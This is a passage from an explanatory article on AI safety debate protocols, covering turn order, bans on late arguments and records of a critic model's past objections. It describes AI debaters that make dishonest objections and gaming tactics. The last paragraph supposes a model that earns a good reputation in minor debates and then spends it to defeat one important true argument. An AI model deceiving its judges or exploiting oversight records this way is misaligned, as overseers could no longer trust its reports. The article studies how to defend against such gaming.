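The stake also has to be worth more than the debate itself, because a debater who expects to lose anyway has little to fear from losing. A reader of the 2020 write-up raised this problem with a version of cross-examination that Barnes and colleagues had designed for teams of two. A debater who suspected an opponent of changing the meaning of an earlier statement could challenge them. The opponent's partner, who had seen only the earlier part of the debate, would answer the same question, and the challenger's partner would guess which answer came from whom. A correct guess won the debate. The reader pointed out that even if a wrong guess lost it, a team would challenge as soon as its chance of convincing the judge fell below 50 per cent, since a blind guess is right half the time. The reader concluded that a baseless challenge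 should have almost no chance of success.

### Changing who speaks when

Competitive human debate has an older solution to the last-turn problem. In American policy debate, each speaker gives a constructive speech and later a rebuttal, and may introduce arguments only in the constructive speech. The side that defends the proposal speaks first and last. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* recommends trying the same structure with AI debaters.

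A ban on new arguments in the last turn stops a critic from saving a false objection until nobody can answer it. The proposer's answer gives the judge new evidence if it contains something the judge can check, such as a missing calculation. But a critic can just as easily claim in its first speech that there is a flaw somewhere, so the ban does not remove the symmetry between true and obfuscated arguments.

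The ban can also exclude a real flaw that the critic finds late. If a critic has an independent 5 per cent chance of finding the flaw before each of three turns, it has a 14 per cent chance of finding it in time to use it. If the critic may not raise a flaw it first finds between the second and third turns, that chance falls to 10 per cent. Elasky's version of the rule would allow a late argument that answers a new development, but not one that is late because the critic needed more time.

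Critics may respond by listing every objection they can think of at the start. Human policy debaters read at about 300 words per minute to fit more arguments into a fixed time. In an experiment by Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate as a training method, critics had no hidden space for reasoning, so they often named several supposed flaws and withdrew them before settling on a real one. The researchers warn that by then the judge would be very suspicious. An honest critic who lists many weak objections could therefore do worse than a dishonest one who makes a single confident claim.

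Giving the proposer the last word has had mixed results. Google DeepMind's researchers found that a final reply from the proposer helped the weakened judge keep its verdicts accurate but made no difference with the normal judge. The proposer used its reply partly to respond with capital letters and accusations, although the judge seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics. Arcadia Alignment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to generate many possible solutions, criticisms and replies, then selected those that did best with a weaker judge, as a substitute for training that takes less compute. Adding a reply made the selected solutions more accurate on programming problems and visual puzzles but less accurate on formal proofs. The main results cover only 28 questions. Elasky and colleagues found no measurable benefit from further rounds in their own tests.

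Simultaneous speeches make a debate fairer by removing the advantage of seeing what the opponent has just said, but they don't give the judge new evidence about a hidden flaw. Barnes and colleagues adopted them in 2019. Only later turns can be simultaneous, because a critic has to read a solution before criticising it. Elasky pointed out that both sides might still save their best arguments for the final speech. Those arguments would then go unanswered, and the judge would know less than if the speeches had alternated.

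### Keeping a record of objections

When checks within one debate aren't enough, evidence from other debates can help. Developers could give a model many arguments whose conclusions they know to be true or false and record how often it objects to each kind. They wouldn't need to know where the flaws were. For example, they could establish the right answer to a physics question by experiment and then have debaters write long arguments for a wrong one.

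Suppose the record shows that the model objects to 90 per cent of false arguments and 30 per cent of true ones. Its objection to a new argument of the same kind then triples the odds that the argument is false, so a judge who started from even odds should now be 75 per cent sure that it is false. The objection separates false arguments from true ones with an ε of at least 0.6 instead of 0.05. If the record shows 90 per cent for both, the judge should ignore the objection. A record of twenty true arguments is enough for a rough estimate, because a model that objects to 30 per cent of true arguments would object to about 6 of them, and one that objects to 90 per cent would object to about 18.

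Some evidence suggests that models have useful knowledge that their objections don't convey. In a separate experiment, Google DeepMind's researchers gave the critic fixed solutions and rewarded it when its verdict of correct or incorrect matched the known answer. It learned to do this accurately. When they rewarded it instead for convincing the judge of the true verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or its feedback was too noisy. A judge might therefore learn more from the critic's verdict and past accuracy than from its arguments. This has worked on competition mathematics, but nobody seems to have tried it on obfuscated arguments.

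A record is useful only while the model behaves as it did when developers compiled the record. The critic that often conceded early in training rarely did so later, so an old record would have made its objections look much more informative than they were. Developers would have to keep testing the model during training and reward it for conceding when the other side is right. Elasky noted that concessions make little sense in the propose-and-criticise format unless the critic is rewarded for them.

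A model that knows about the record could also object honestly in many minor debates, then use its good reputation to defeat one true argument that matters. As with audits, a record reduces this risk only if the model can't tell which debates are important or which have known answers. Long arguments about questions that nobody can settle are the hardest to include in the record, because nobody can check whether past objections to them were right.
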